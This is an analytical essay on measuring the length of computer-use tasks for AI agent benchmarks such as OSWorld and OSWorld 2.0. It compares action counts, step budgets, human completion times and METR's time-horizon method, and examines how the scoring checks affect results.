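The score starts as the human count divided by the agent's steps, averaged over all tasks, with failed runs counted as zero. It is then reduced according to how much of the step budget the failed runs used. Agent S2 succeeded on 41.4% of tasks and had an efficiency score of 15.6% with the single-action counts and 9.6% with the grouped ones. Its success rate is 2.7 and 4.3 times these scores, respectively.

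Both ratios therefore include a penalty for the agent's steps on failed tasks. The earlier draft gave Agent S2's scores without this penalty, as 28.2% and 17.4%. By those figures, its successful runs took roughly 1.5 times as many steps as the single-action solutions and 2.4 times as many as the grouped ones. On the single-action count, the agent is much closer to a person when it succeeds than the headline suggests.

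### Several actions in one step

The number of steps also depends on how the evaluation lets the agent act. A tool call is a request for one action, such as a click or a key press. *OSWorld 2.0* tested Claude models in one setting that allowed a single tool call per step and another that let them batch several.

| Model and setting | Tool calls per task | Steps per task | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
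| Claude Opus 4.8, one call per step | 190.5 | 190.5 | 18.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, batched | 481.8 | 103 | 20.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one call per step | 318.4 | 318.4 | 13.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, batched | 597.1 | 160.7 | 18.2% |

With batching, Claude Opus 4.8 made two and a half times as many tool calls per task but took only a little over half as many steps. The tasks therefore became longer by the first measure and shorter by the second. Both settings used the same 108 tasks, so neither change reflects a difference in the work required.

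A model may make more calls when they take little effort, for example by adding a pause or a check to a batch. In a separate analysis of agents' runs on these tasks, 13.9% of the actions were waits, so a higher action count doesn't necessarily mean the agent got more done.

*OSWorld 2.0* describes its tasks as requiring 318 tool calls on average, but that is the number Claude Opus 4.7 made without batching. Claude Opus 4.8 completed more tasks with an average of 190.5 calls. The figure of 318 therefore applies to one model in one setting, although the tasks are long, since the median one takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours.

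Agents can also differ in this way without an explicit batching option. In *OSWorld-Pro*, Kimi K3 averaged 42.2 steps per task but wrote more text than any other model, about 126,000 tokens (word fragments). Zhilin Wang and colleagues suggest it packed more actions into each step.

### When the step budget ends the run

Whether an agent runs out of steps depends on the agent as well as the task's length. The number of steps it needs is roughly the human action count multiplied by the agent's overhead (the number of actions it takes for each human action), divided by the number of actions it fits into each step. Under OSWorld's original limit of 15 steps, an agent that took one action per step and followed the reference solutions exactly would have run out of steps on every task with more than 15 actions, including the about 12% of tasks with more than 20. At one action per step, an agent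 that needed 2.5 times as many actions as the reference solutions would have had just enough steps for a task of median length and would have failed any longer one.

However, the early agents wrote their actions as code, so they could put several into one step. At seven actions per step, even the 104-action exam task would fit into 15 steps. So whether an agent could finish a task within the step limit depended on how it grouped its actions as well as on the task.

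The limit explains only some of the early failures. The average number of steps that failed runs used can be calculated from the penalties listed for them in the draft of OSWorld-Human. GPT-4 reading the accessibility tree, the best agent in the original OSWorld evaluation, used on average about 5 of its 15 steps when it failed. At most a third of its failed runs can therefore have reached the limit, and the true share was probably lower. The open model Llama-3-70B used about 11 of its 15 steps when it failed, so the limit may have mattered more for it. But it completed only 1.6% of the tasks, and many of its longer runs may have been making no progress.

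A higher step limit can still change individual results. Agent S2 took 50 steps to create the restricted user account, which was its limit. GTA1 needed 54 steps and had a limit of 100, so it would have failed under Agent S2's limit.

An equal step budget doesn't limit agents to the same number of actions if some can batch several tool calls into one step. *OSWorld 2.0* allowed 500 steps both with and without batching. With batching, Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 597.1 tool calls per task, more than the 500 it could have made at one call per step. Some of its improvement with batching may therefore have come from being able to make more calls, although the shorter sequence of steps could also have helped.

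Researchers can check whether cutting runs off at a step limit lowers an agent's score by running the same agent with several limits. GPT-5.5 scored about 14% on *OSWorld 2.0* whether the limit was 150, 300 or 500 steps, so the limit was not lowering its score on those tasks.

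## What does human completion time measure?

Human completion time is how long a specified kind of person takes to finish a task. Unlike an action count, it should rise when some actions are hard to work out, because people slow down to read, search or think. But it depends heavily on the kind of person chosen and on whether researchers measured the time or estimated it.

### OSWorld's timing study

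Xie and colleagues timed computer science students on OSWorld's tasks. The students had basic computer skills but had not seen the tasks or used the software before, though they had almost certainly used Chrome. Their median time was 111.94 seconds per task, and a significant number of tasks took them 900 seconds or more. The researchers ran the same study on 100 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark made up entirely of website tasks. There the median was 35.38 seconds, and people got 88% of the tasks right, compared with 72.36% on OSWorld.

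By this measure, OSWorld's tasks are about three times as long as WebArena's. Part of the difference probably comes from how familiar the students are with the software rather than how much work the tasks require, since students use websites every day but may never have edited an image in GIMP.

The action counts fit Epoch AI's expectation that many of the longest times come from learning unfamiliar programs. The reference solutions for GIMP tasks average only 2.8 actions, so any student who took several minutes on one must have spent very little of that time clicking.

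The students' success rates are less helpful because they varied little, from 70.51% to 75.00% across the benchmark's five groups of software. The group containing GIMP and the code editor was slightly above average at 73.47%. If unfamiliar software hindered the students, it seems to have slowed them down rather than lowered their success rate. That group isn't a good test, though, because computer science students probably find a new code editor much easier to learn than a new image editor.

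Learning also makes a task's time depend on when the student did it. A student who did several GIMP tasks in a row would have spent extra time on the first one, whichever task that was.

### Predicting a practised user's time

To judge how much of the 112 seconds went on learning and searching, it helps to know how long a practised user would need. Stuart Card, Thomas Moran and Allen Newell published a way to estimate this in 1980, the keystroke-level model. It breaks a task down into small operations, gives each one a standard time and adds the times up. Kieras (1993), in *Using the Keystroke-Level Model to Estimate Execution Times*, recommends these values:

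| Operation | Time |
|---|---|
| Press a key (average typist who is not a secretary) | 0.28 seconds |
| Point at something with the mouse | 1.1 seconds |
| Click the mouse button | 0.2 seconds |
| Move a hand between mouse and keyboard | 0.4 seconds |
| Pause to think or to find something on the screen | 1.2 seconds |
| Wait for the computer | Depends on the system |

Card, Moran and Newell used 1.35 seconds for the mental pause, and their other values were much the same. Finding a button on the screen, pointing at it and clicking it therefore takes about 2.5 seconds.

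Card, Moran and Newell's model covers people who know what to do and make no mistakes. They tested it on 28 regular users of text editors, drawing programs and system commands, and its predicted times were typically off by about 21%. But the experimenters told the users which method to follow and discarded nearly a third of the attempts because the user had made a significant mistake or used another method. The model also leaves out the time a person spends working out what to do next, which can be considerable even for an expert. In another experiment, an engineer with about 300 hours of practice in a chip-layout program spent about half of the session working out what to do next.

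Inexperienced users make more mental pauses. In Kieras's example of dragging a file to the trash on an old Macintosh, an experienced user takes 5.9 seconds and pauses twice, once to decide to delete the file and once to find its icon. A new user pauses five more times, to find the trash can, to check that the file is selected, to check that the trash can has lit up, to check that it is bulging, and to look for the original window. Kieras gives a total of 12.6 seconds for the new user, although the standard times add up to 11.9. Either way, the new user takes about twice as long to make the same movements.

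### Nineteen seconds per action

OSWorld's median task takes six actions, and the median time was 112 seconds, which suggests about 19 seconds per action. The keystroke-level model predicts a total of 15 seconds for six clicks. Even if the students checked the screen after every click, as Kieras's new user does, six clicks should have taken only about 22 seconds.

However, this calculation divides one median by another, and the task with the median time may not be the task with the median number of actions. Suppose a benchmark has three tasks. One needs 2 actions and takes 110 seconds, another needs 6 and takes 20 seconds, and the last needs 100 and takes 300 seconds. Dividing the median time of 110 seconds by the median of 6 actions gives about 18 seconds per action, but two of the three tasks take around 3 seconds per action, close to the model's prediction for a click.

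A more cautious calculation avoids this problem. Half of OSWorld's tasks took 112 seconds or more, but only about 12% need more than 20 actions. So at least 38% of the tasks took 112 seconds or more and need 20 actions or fewer, which means at least 5.6 seconds per action. That is still more than twice the model's figure for a click, and the gap would be much larger for a task with 6 actions. The bound is approximate because the action counts leave out eight tasks and the students may not have followed the reference solutions.

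So on a large share of tasks, the students spent most of their time on something other than routine pointing and clicking. They must have spent some of it finding commands and undoing mistakes, and some reading the instruction and the files. They may also have spent some of it typing. An average typist needs 56 seconds for a text of 200 characters, and Kieras's slowest typist needs four minutes, but an agent can enter it in one action. Typing therefore makes a task longer for a person without making it noticeably harder for an agent. Time spent looking for the right menu is a better sign that a task will be hard for an agent, because an agent that doesn't know the program has to look for it too.

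Researchers could apply the keystroke-level model to every reference solution to estimate a practised user's time without recruiting anyone. The estimate would be close to a weighted action count, with extra time for long pieces of text. Subtracting it from the students' times would show roughly how long they spent reading, searching and recovering from errors on each task.

### The slow tasks were also the ones people got wrong

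Xie and colleagues compared the students' success in the three time groups with that of a GPT-4V agent, which received screenshots with a numbered box around each element it could select.

| Human time | Number of tasks | Students' success | GPT-4V's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 60 seconds | 106 | 84.91% | 16.78% |
| 60 to 180 seconds | 148 | 81.08% | 13.12% |
| Over 180 seconds | 115 | 49.57% | 4.59% |

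Xie and colleagues give the size of each group as a percentage, but the number of tasks in each can be worked out from the students' success rates. The three rates match 90 correct out of 106, 120 out of 148 and 57 out of 115. These add up to 267 out of 369, which matches the overall rate of 72.36%. The published share for the slowest group, 30.17%, is probably a misprint for 31.17%, since the three published shares add up to only 99%.

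These whole numbers suggest that the study counted one result per task. If so, one person's speed decided which group a task went into. A student who was slow to read the instruction or had never opened the program could have moved a short task into the slowest group.

The groups differ in success rate as well as duration. Students failed 102 tasks, and 58 of these were in the slowest group, where they make up about half of the tasks. The recorded times for those 58 tasks show how long someone worked before stopping with a wrong result, not how long the task takes to complete.

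Slow tasks and failed tasks overlap, perhaps because the slow tasks contain harder steps. They may also contain more steps, and errors compound for people as well as agents. Xie and colleagues saw students make careless errors in repetitive work. Suppose a typical task took 40 seconds in the fastest group, 110 in the middle group and 300 in the slowest. If people were equally likely to fail in every second of work, a success rate of 85% in the fastest group would imply about 64% in the middle group and 29% in the slowest. The students did better than that in the middle and slowest groups, so harder steps aren't needed to explain the decline.

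The cause can also run the other way, with mistakes making a task take longer. A student who chooses the wrong menu has to back out and try again, which takes time and makes failure more likely. A single person's time includes such detours, so it is a realised length, like an agent's step count. Human times exclude the agent's own detours, but if people and agents make mistakes in the same places, agents' success will fall as human time rises, even among tasks that require equal work.

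Faulty tasks would have the same effect. Epoch AI suggests that the students' errors came from ambiguous instructions, invalid tasks and too little motivation for the difficulty of the work. A student may spend several minutes on an instruction that makes no sense and still fail, and an agent will probably fail too.

GPT-4V's results follow the students' quite closely. Its success rate fell by less than 4 percentage points between the fastest and the middle group, which could easily be chance with groups this size. It fell more clearly in the slowest group, where the students' success also fell sharply. GPT-4V passed the equivalent of only about five tasks in that group, and Xie and colleagues note that luck on the deliberately impossible tasks may have contributed.

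Xie and colleagues describe the students' decline as slight compared with the agent's, but that depends on the measure. From the fastest group of tasks to the slowest, GPT-4V's success rate fell by a factor of 3.7 and the students' by a factor of 1.7. Measured in odds (successes per failure), the students' decline was larger. Their odds fell from 5.6 to about 1, a factor of nearly 6, while GPT-4V's fell from about 0.20 to 0.05, a factor of about 4. Odds are often better for comparing a high success rate with a low one, because a rate of 17% has little room to fall. By that measure, the slow tasks were harder for both the students and the agent, rather than especially hard for the agent.

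### Skill and context

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes the people METR timed on its software tasks as skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. On most of the longer tasks, METR paid them bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than other participants.

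But these professionals did not know the particular projects they worked on, and they generally received the same instructions and tools as the agents. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares them to a new hire or a freelance contractor with little or no prior context. METR therefore expects its times to overestimate how long an expert who does equivalent work every day would take.

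METR had contractors fix a small set of issues in its own software, and they took 5 to 18 times as long as the software's maintainers. Agents did about as well on these issues as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would. This makes sense, because an agent also starts without knowing the project. A newcomer's time may therefore predict an agent's success better, but it is a worse measure of required length, since it also includes the time needed to learn about the project.

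Newcomers take between 5 and 18 times as long as experts, so the choice of whom to time affects how tasks compare. Two fixes that take a maintainer equally long could differ more than threefold for a contractor, and a researcher would then place them at different points on the scale. If the ratio were always ten, the choice would hardly matter for comparing tasks, because every task would lengthen in the same proportion.

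Learning time may also lengthen short tasks proportionally more than long ones. If a newcomer needs half an hour to understand a project, a five-minute fix takes 35 minutes, seven times as long, while a four-hour job takes four and a half hours. The longer job is 48 times the length of the shorter one for the maintainer, but less than 8 times for the newcomer. In OSWorld, a student's first few minutes in GIMP could distort the times in the same way.

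METR's shortest tasks are single decisions that take between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. METR's own employees did these tasks, which Kwa and colleagues designed to leave out the time a person needs to take in the context. Unlike the longer times in the suite, the shortest times therefore mostly exclude getting to know the material.

These differences make it risky to put times from separate benchmarks on one scale. OSWorld's 112 seconds is a time for students new to the software, while the 1.6 hours reported for OSWorld 2.0 is for a skilled person.

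### Measured and estimated times

Timing people is expensive, particularly on long tasks. Kwa and colleagues had human results for 148 of their 169 tasks. For the other 21, researchers estimated the time from evidence such as quality-control runs and similar tasks that people had completed. Another six tasks count as eight hours because METR fixed the duration in advance, so that figure doesn't measure how long people took to reach a set goal. People tried to get the best result they could on these tasks, and METR used their average score after seven to nine hours as the standard for success.

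Errors in estimated completion times may depend on task length. Most of METR's longer tasks have no human timings, as one of the study's main authors acknowledges in a note (METR, 2026). Random errors in the estimates would do little harm, but if researchers consistently overestimate or underestimate long tasks, the long end of the scale will be wrong while the short end remains accurate.

Kwa and colleagues found a bias of this kind in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs. Annotators had estimated how long each repair would take an engineer who knew the code. Their estimates were lower than the times METR's contractors took, especially for the easiest repairs. If short tasks are underestimated by a larger proportion than long ones, the range of lengths looks wider than it is, and an agent's success appears to fall more gently each time the length doubles. Part of the bias probably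 comes from a difference in familiarity with the code between the contractors and the engineers the annotators had in mind, rather than from bad guessing.

When several people complete the same task, researchers also have to choose an average. METR uses the geometric mean, which for two people is the square root of the product of their times. If one person takes 10 minutes and another takes 40, the geometric mean is 20 minutes and the ordinary mean is 25. Using the ordinary mean would have raised METR's average times by about 25% overall. The geometric mean gives less weight to one very slow person. That is useful if the person was distracted, but misleading if the task itself takes some people much longer.

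### What to do with failed attempts

METR's averages include only successful attempts. On the longer tasks, 286 of 558 attempts succeeded, so the averages leave out nearly half of the data. Leaving out failures tends to make tasks look shorter. If a person gives up after three hours, the task would have taken that person more than three hours, but the attempt does not count. Survival analysis, a set of statistical methods for data in which some people stop before the event of interest, can make use of such attempts. METR says this would have increased the measured lengths, but decided against it because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task.

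METR did correct for failure when it extended its analysis to other benchmarks, including OSWorld. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* defines the corrected time as the expected total time spent if one person after another tried the task until someone succeeded. If an attempt takes time t on average and succeeds with probability p, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average, so the expected total is t/p. For OSWorld, METR divided every completion time by the overall success rate of 72.36%, which raises the median from 112 seconds to about 155.

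The formula assumes that each new person has the same chance of success. If t comes from successful attempts alone, the formula also assumes that failed attempts take just as long. When successful attempts take s and failed ones take f, the expected total time is s + f(1 − p)/p. For example, if half of people pass a task, and successes take 300 seconds and failures take 100, the expected total is 400 seconds, whereas dividing 300 by 0.5 gives 600.

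A single success rate for the whole benchmark also hides a large difference between fast and slow tasks. The students' success rates in the three time groups imply multipliers of 1.18, 1.23 and 2.02.

| Recorded time | METR's single correction | Correction by time group |
|---|---|---|
| 50 seconds | 69 seconds | 59 seconds |
| 300 seconds | 415 seconds | 605 seconds |

The single correction leaves the longer task six times as long as the shorter one, while separate corrections make it about ten times as long. Correcting each task individually would stretch the scale further, but one result per task is not enough to estimate each task's success rate. An invalid task that nobody can pass would have an infinite corrected time.

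Whether to correct completion times for failed attempts depends on what the times are for. METR wants to know how much human labour an agent could replace, and an employer who needs a task done has to pay for the failed attempts too. A researcher who wants to separate length from difficulty is better served by the uncorrected times. If two tasks both take 100 seconds, but 90% of people pass one and 45% pass the other, the correction turns them into tasks of 111 and 222 seconds. The second task then counts as twice as long because it is harder, even though people spent no longer working on it.

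METR did not apply the correction to its own software tasks, where people had often failed because they lacked the relevant expertise or did not try hard enough. METR acknowledges that this may make agents look worse on those tasks than in other domains. People's success rate on the longer tasks was 51%, so a full correction would roughly double the lengths of those tasks. That would probably be too much, given why people failed, but applying no correction means treating every failure as irrelevant. A corrected minute on OSWorld is therefore not quite equivalent to a minute on METR's own tasks.

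## Do agents fail more on tasks that take people longer?

On METR's software tasks, agents fail more often when the tasks take people longer, and the pattern is regular enough for METR to summarize an agent's ability as a single length of time. There is less evidence for computer use. METR's estimate for OSWorld reused part of the pattern from software tasks, and the OSWorld 2.0 results by task length cover only four models, which newer models have since overtaken.

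### METR's time horizon

METR runs an agent on tasks for which it knows how long people take, then fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the successes and failures to estimate the agent's chance of success at each task length. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which that chance is 50%. It doesn't measure how long the agent works, and METR notes that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

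The curve depends on the horizon h and a slope β. For a task that takes people time t:

ln(odds of success) = β × log₂(h / t)

Each doubling of human time multiplies the odds of failure by e^β. On METR's software tasks, β averages about 0.6, so the odds of failure rise by a factor of about 1.8 per doubling. For an agent with a one-hour horizon, the curve gives these success rates:

| Human time | β = 0.6 | β = 0.25 |
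|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 77% | 62% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 23% | 38% |
| 16 hours | 8% | 27% |

Zhao writes the same curve as 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where β is METR's slope divided by ln 2, so a slope of 0.6 on METR's scale is about 0.87 on Zhao's.

The curve describes an average over tasks of similar length, and individual tasks can differ widely from that average. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the model succeeds every time on about a third, fails every time on another third and has mixed results on the rest.

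METR would treat 1,000 one-hour maths problems in a row as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could share the work. By that rule, OSWorld's exam-grading task, which takes 104 actions, counts as a much shorter task, because a different person could grade each student's paper. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem.

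Measurements are also least certain for the longest tasks. METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and it warns on its current page that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable.

### The comparison across domains

In July 2025, METR applied the method to existing benchmarks in other fields. For software, mathematics contests and science questions, the best models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more. For computer use, measured on OSWorld and WebArena, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate, about two years behind. METR suggested that inaccurate mouse clicks might explain the gap, but said this might not explain it on WebArena, where agents could read the page's underlying structure instead of a screenshot.

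METR allowed that a time horizon might not make sense for every benchmark, so it excluded from its main analysis any benchmark on which more than half of the models had a β below 0.25. A β that low means that doubling a task's length raises the odds of failure by less than 28%.

The relation was weak for questions about videos. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes long and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that trend continued, its success would fall below 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes. METR also ran GPT-4o-mini on a benchmark that marks which parts of each video a question depends on. Doubling the length of the relevant parts lowered success by less than one percentage point, and the true effect could have been zero.

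METR's explanation is that a longer video doesn't require more steps, because the question stays about the same length. People can also skip through a video, so its length is a poor guide to how long they take. The result is therefore weak evidence against human time as a predictor, but it is a reason for caution about measures that only look like task length.

A steep slope also needs careful interpretation, because β measures how fast success falls as human time rises, whatever the reason. It would be high on a benchmark where the slow tasks contained harder steps. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, β was much higher than 0.6, and METR suspected that the hard problems there are harder in ways other than being longer.

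### OSWorld's borrowed slope

For OSWorld, METR had only each agent's overall score, and one score can't determine both h and β. So it assumed that β was 0.6, as on its software tasks, and looked for the horizon h that would reproduce the score.

This procedure produces a horizon whether or not agents do worse on OSWorld's slower tasks. METR couldn't apply its rule for excluding benchmarks with a weak slope, because it had no measured slope for OSWorld. The OSWorld estimate therefore assumes that success falls with human time and can't be evidence that it does. METR described the estimate as highly uncertain and put task-level results for OSWorld and WebArena at the top of its list of future experiments.

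A simplified example shows how much depends on the assumed slope. Suppose every OSWorld task takes 155 seconds, the median after METR's correction for human failures. An agent's score then implies these horizons:

| Score | β = 0.25 | β = 0.6 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 7 seconds | 44 seconds | 72 seconds |
| 50% | 155 seconds | 155 seconds | 155 seconds |
| 86% | 6.6 hours | 21 minutes | 9 minutes |

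The slope has a large effect on the horizon when the score is far from 50%, and none at 50%. In early 2025, when agents scored below 50%, a flatter slope would have made the gap between computer use and software even larger. At 86%, Claude Fable 5's score on OSWorld-Verified, the horizon could be anything from a few minutes to most of a working day, depending on the slope. Faulty tasks also affect the horizon more at high scores. If 5% of the tasks reject every correct solution, the agent passes about 91% of the others, and the 21-minute horizon becomes 35 minutes.

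METR's assumption may still have been reasonable. OSWorld's original time groups allow a rough check for one 2024 agent, which used GPT-4V. If typical tasks in the fastest and slowest groups took 40 and 300 seconds, the fall in the agent's success rate implies a slope (β) of about 0.5. But the agent passed only about five tasks in the slowest group, and much better agents might have a different slope.

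### OSWorld 2.0's tasks and timings

XLANG Lab released OSWorld 2.0, which has 108 tasks, in June 2026. It required the difficulty to come from steps that depend on one another, and rejected tasks that were long only because they repeated an operation or joined unrelated jobs. Some tasks change while the agent is working. In one, the agent fills in purchase orders under budget rules that a manager has posted in a team chat, and later messages add an exception and then raise the budget. In others, the agent has to notice that information is missing and ask a simulated user for it.

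Two annotators independently timed each task and gave a range, such as 10–30 minutes or 2–5 hours. XLANG Lab took the midpoint of each range and, where the annotators differed, the geometric mean of the two midpoints. The measurements are coarse, and many tasks share the same value.

*OSWorld 2.0* describes its median task time of about 1.6 hours as 48 times longer than the original OSWorld's, but it timed skilled users, while the original timed students who were new to the tasks. If skilled users needed half as long as the students on the original tasks, the ratio would be nearly 100. The ratio is much smaller when tasks are measured in agents' steps. Agents averaged about 30 steps per task on the original benchmark, and the two Claude Opus models took roughly 6 to 11 times as many on OSWorld 2.0 without batching.

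XLANG Lab divided the tasks into five groups by human time and reported the share that each of four models completed in full.

| Human time | Tasks | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 minutes | 25 | 24.0% | 20.0% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| 45 to 90 minutes | 21 | 19.0% | 19.0% | 14.3% | 9.5% |
| 90 to 137 minutes | 24 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 8.3% | 4.2% |
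| 137 to 163 minutes | 21 | 4.8% | 5.0% | 9.5% | 0% |
| 163 minutes or more | 17 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

*OSWorld 2.0* concludes from this that task length remains a hard limit for current agents.

### How steep the decline is

The percentages are based on very few completed tasks. GPT-5.5 completed 6, 4, 4, 1 and 0 tasks in the five groups. Its success rate barely changes up to 137 minutes and then drops, from 14 of 70 tasks below that point to 1 of 38 above it. If length made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance only about 1% of the time, or somewhat more often because the cut-off was chosen after seeing the results. The decline is therefore probably real, but its shape is unclear. Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate hardly declines until the last group.

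All four models completed none of the 17 longest tasks, but an agent with a 10% chance of completing each one would also complete none about one time in six. The four zeros are weaker evidence than four independent results would be, because the models faced the same tasks, and a few very hard or faulty ones would have lowered all four results.

GPT-5.5's score didn't change under lower step limits, which suggests that the limits don't explain its drop on longer tasks. XLANG Lab analyzed the runs and found that step or time limits substantially held back only 1 of GPT-5.5's 108 attempts. They held back 26 of Claude Opus 4.7's attempts to that degree, so they may have contributed to its failures on long tasks.

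The results also give an estimate of the slope that METR had to assume for OSWorld. If typical tasks in the five groups take 30, 65, 110, 150 and 210 minutes, a logistic curve fitted to the results has a β of roughly 0.6 for both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, about the same as on METR's software tasks. But the agents completed so few tasks that a slope near zero or above 1 would also be plausible. On this curve, GPT-5.5's 50% horizon would be around ten minutes, which is an extrapolation because almost all of the benchmark's tasks are longer than that.

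### Tasks that are quick for people and hard for agents

*OSWorld 2.0* compares human and agent difficulty and concludes instead that time trends from software transfer only partly to computer use. It groups the tasks by how long they take people, and calls a task hard for agents if five models' average partial score on it was below 0.3 and easy if it was above 0.7.

| Human time | Tasks | Hard for agents |
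|---|---|---|
| Under 30 minutes | 9 | 4 (44.4%) |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 61 | 35 (57.4%) |
| Over 2 hours | 38 | 29 (76.3%) |

XLANG Lab published only the percentages, but 9, 61 and 38 are the only group sizes that add up to 108 and give those percentages. The two longest groups in the earlier table also total 38 tasks.

Agents had more trouble with the slower tasks here too. XLANG Lab's doubts come from the quickest group, where only one task was easy for agents, four were medium and four were hard. Nine tasks provide very little evidence, so the true share of hard tasks among similar quick ones could plausibly be anywhere from about 14% to 79%.

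The thresholds, which XLANG Lab calls illustrative, also make it hard for a task to count as easy. The five models appear to be the four in the earlier table and Qwen 3.7-Plus, and their overall partial scores average about 37%. If Qwen and MiniMax M3 score zero on a task and the other three complete it perfectly, the average is 0.6 and the task counts as medium.

XLANG Lab contrasts its result with METR's finding that success depends mainly on how long a task takes people. But GPT-5's results show many exceptions of the same kind among METR's software tasks. A β of 0.6 is compatible with a few quick tasks being hard for agents.

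The step counts in the same analysis are harder to interpret. They show 18.9% of the easiest group averaging 301 to 450 steps, which isn't possible with nine tasks, since one task would be 11.1% of the group and two would be 22.2%. XLANG Lab may have grouped the tasks differently for the step counts, so the figures are a poor basis for comparing agents' steps with their success.

The proposed explanation is still plausible. A person can easily close a pop-up that drifts across the screen, but an agent chooses where to click from a screenshot, and the pop-up has moved by the time it clicks. Six of the 108 tasks have displays that keep changing like this. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed none of them. GPT-5.5 completed half, its highest rate on any of the ten kinds of challenge that XLANG Lab tracked. In one of them, a browser game about a running dinosaur, it succeeded by adding a script to the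 page to monitor the game and press the keys, rather than by reacting quickly itself.

Other work on computer use also finds that different things make tasks hard for people and for agents. *OS-Omni* (2026) observes that people cope well with small interface changes and unexpected dialogs but can be slow at repetitive data entry. Agents can be quick when the screen is simple and the goal is explicit, but they struggle with crowded layouts and with confirming that a file was saved. Human time would then understate how hard a short task on a crowded screen is for an agent.

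Human time may predict an agent's effort better than its success. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) compared people with an agent on 84 tasks in terminal programs with text-based menus and forms. The agent tended to write more reasoning on tasks that took people longer, with a rank correlation of 0.62, where 1 would mean an identical order. But the agent usually completed five tasks that people usually failed, and usually failed six that people usually completed.

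### When every check has to pass

OSWorld 2.0's scripts make an average of 27.25 checks per task, and binary completion requires all of them to pass. In one run of the expense-claim task, an agent worked for 493 steps across five applications. It collected the receipts, compared them with bank records and submitted the claim, but there were small errors in the location for the daily allowance, and a few images were missing from the attachments. The run earned a partial score of 0.76 but counted as a failure under binary completion.

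Longer tasks may have more checks, which would make the scoring stricter as tasks get longer. *OSWorld 2.0* reports the average number of checks but not how the number varies with human time. The effect could be as large as that of adding steps in the null model. If an agent had an independent 95% chance of passing each check, going from 10 checks to 40 would lower completion from 60% to 13%.

Some of that decline would reflect differences in the amount of work, because a task with more parts needs more checks. The rest would depend on how thoroughly the annotators tested the result. If two tasks involve the same work but one has 10 checks and the other has 40, the script with 40 checks will catch mistakes that the other misses.

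More checks also mean more chances for the kind of scoring error that Qian's audit found. If each check wrongly fails a correct result 1% of the time, a perfect run fails about 10% of the time with 10 checks and 33% with 40. For example, in a visa application task, Claude Opus 4.7 noticed that a financial certificate showed too little money, asked the user for a new one and submitted the form. It still lost points, which XLANG Lab attributes to a fault in the scoring script. In the analysis of runs, 31% to 43% of each model's attempts were flagged for a possible mismatch between the task and its scoring or environment.

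However, treating the checks as independent exaggerates the problem, because passes and failures cluster by task. Claude Opus 4.8 had an average partial score of 54.8%. If it had passed each of 27 checks independently at that rate, it would almost never have completed a task, but it completed 20.6% of tasks.

All-or-nothing scoring can't explain the whole decline, either, because partial scores also fall as human time increases. In the comparison of human and agent difficulty, the share of tasks with a five-model average partial score below 0.3 rises from 44% to 76%. *OSWorld 2.0* says in its introduction that partial scores stay high even on the longest tasks, which is hard to reconcile with 29 of the 38 tasks over two hours averaging below 0.3. The strongest models may have scored higher than the average, but *OSWorld 2.0* doesn't give their partial scores by human time.

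Partial scores can fall with task length for the separate reason that one early mistake can make many later checks fail. For example, an agent that reads the wrong budget rule may get every purchase order wrong.

### Newer models

Scores have risen quickly since June. In early December 2026, the *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard kept by Snorkel AI, a partner in the project, had Claude Opus 5 in first place with 44.3% binary completion and a partial score of 77.7%. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 followed with 39.3% and 69.6%. The best result in June was Claude Opus 4.8's 20.6%.

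The leaderboard has a second entry for Claude Opus 5 with the same listed settings, at 31.4% binary completion. The two figures are consistent with 43 of 97 tasks and 33 of 105, so the runs may have covered different numbers of tasks. Counting the eleven tasks missing from the higher entry as failures would lower it to 39.8%, still at least eight points above the other entry. Steel.dev warns that the June and August releases of the benchmark differ in both tasks and grading. It lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 41.7% binary completion, but Anthropic had modified the tasks and the grading for that run.

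Companies and trackers also publish different scores. OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, which is a partial score on the tasks that work without internet access. Epoch AI charts binary completion, so its figures look much lower.

These overall scores don't show whether the newer models still fail on the longest tasks. Snorkel AI says that completion approaches zero on those tasks, but its page gives no new results by task length. If Claude Opus 5 completed 43 of the 108 tasks, it might have completed about 40% at every length, or 61% of the tasks under 137 minutes and none of the longer ones.

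## Do counts of applications or files measure length?

Counting the applications in a task takes much less work than timing people or writing out every click, because an annotator can often get the number from the instruction alone. But the count doesn't measure how much the agent has to do in each application. A count of files has the same weakness and is harder to define.

The two OSWorld benchmarks show that the number of applications per task can grow much less than the number of steps. According to *OSWorld 2.0*, its tasks involve 2.44 applications on average, compared with 1.35 in the original benchmark. Agents' steps per task rose from about 30 to over 250. Steps per application therefore rose from roughly 22 to over 100, so the newer tasks are longer mainly because they require more work in each application.

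### What counts as an application

Websites are the hardest to count. The expense-claim task in OSWorld 2.0 uses a reimbursement portal, an email account and a bank, all of which the agent can open in one browser, so the task uses one program but three services. *OSWorld 2.0* counts each website that the benchmark hosts itself as a separate service, because these sites stand in for real platforms. It counts incidental browsing on the open web as Chrome, so ten public websites add one application, while two of the benchmark's own sites add two.

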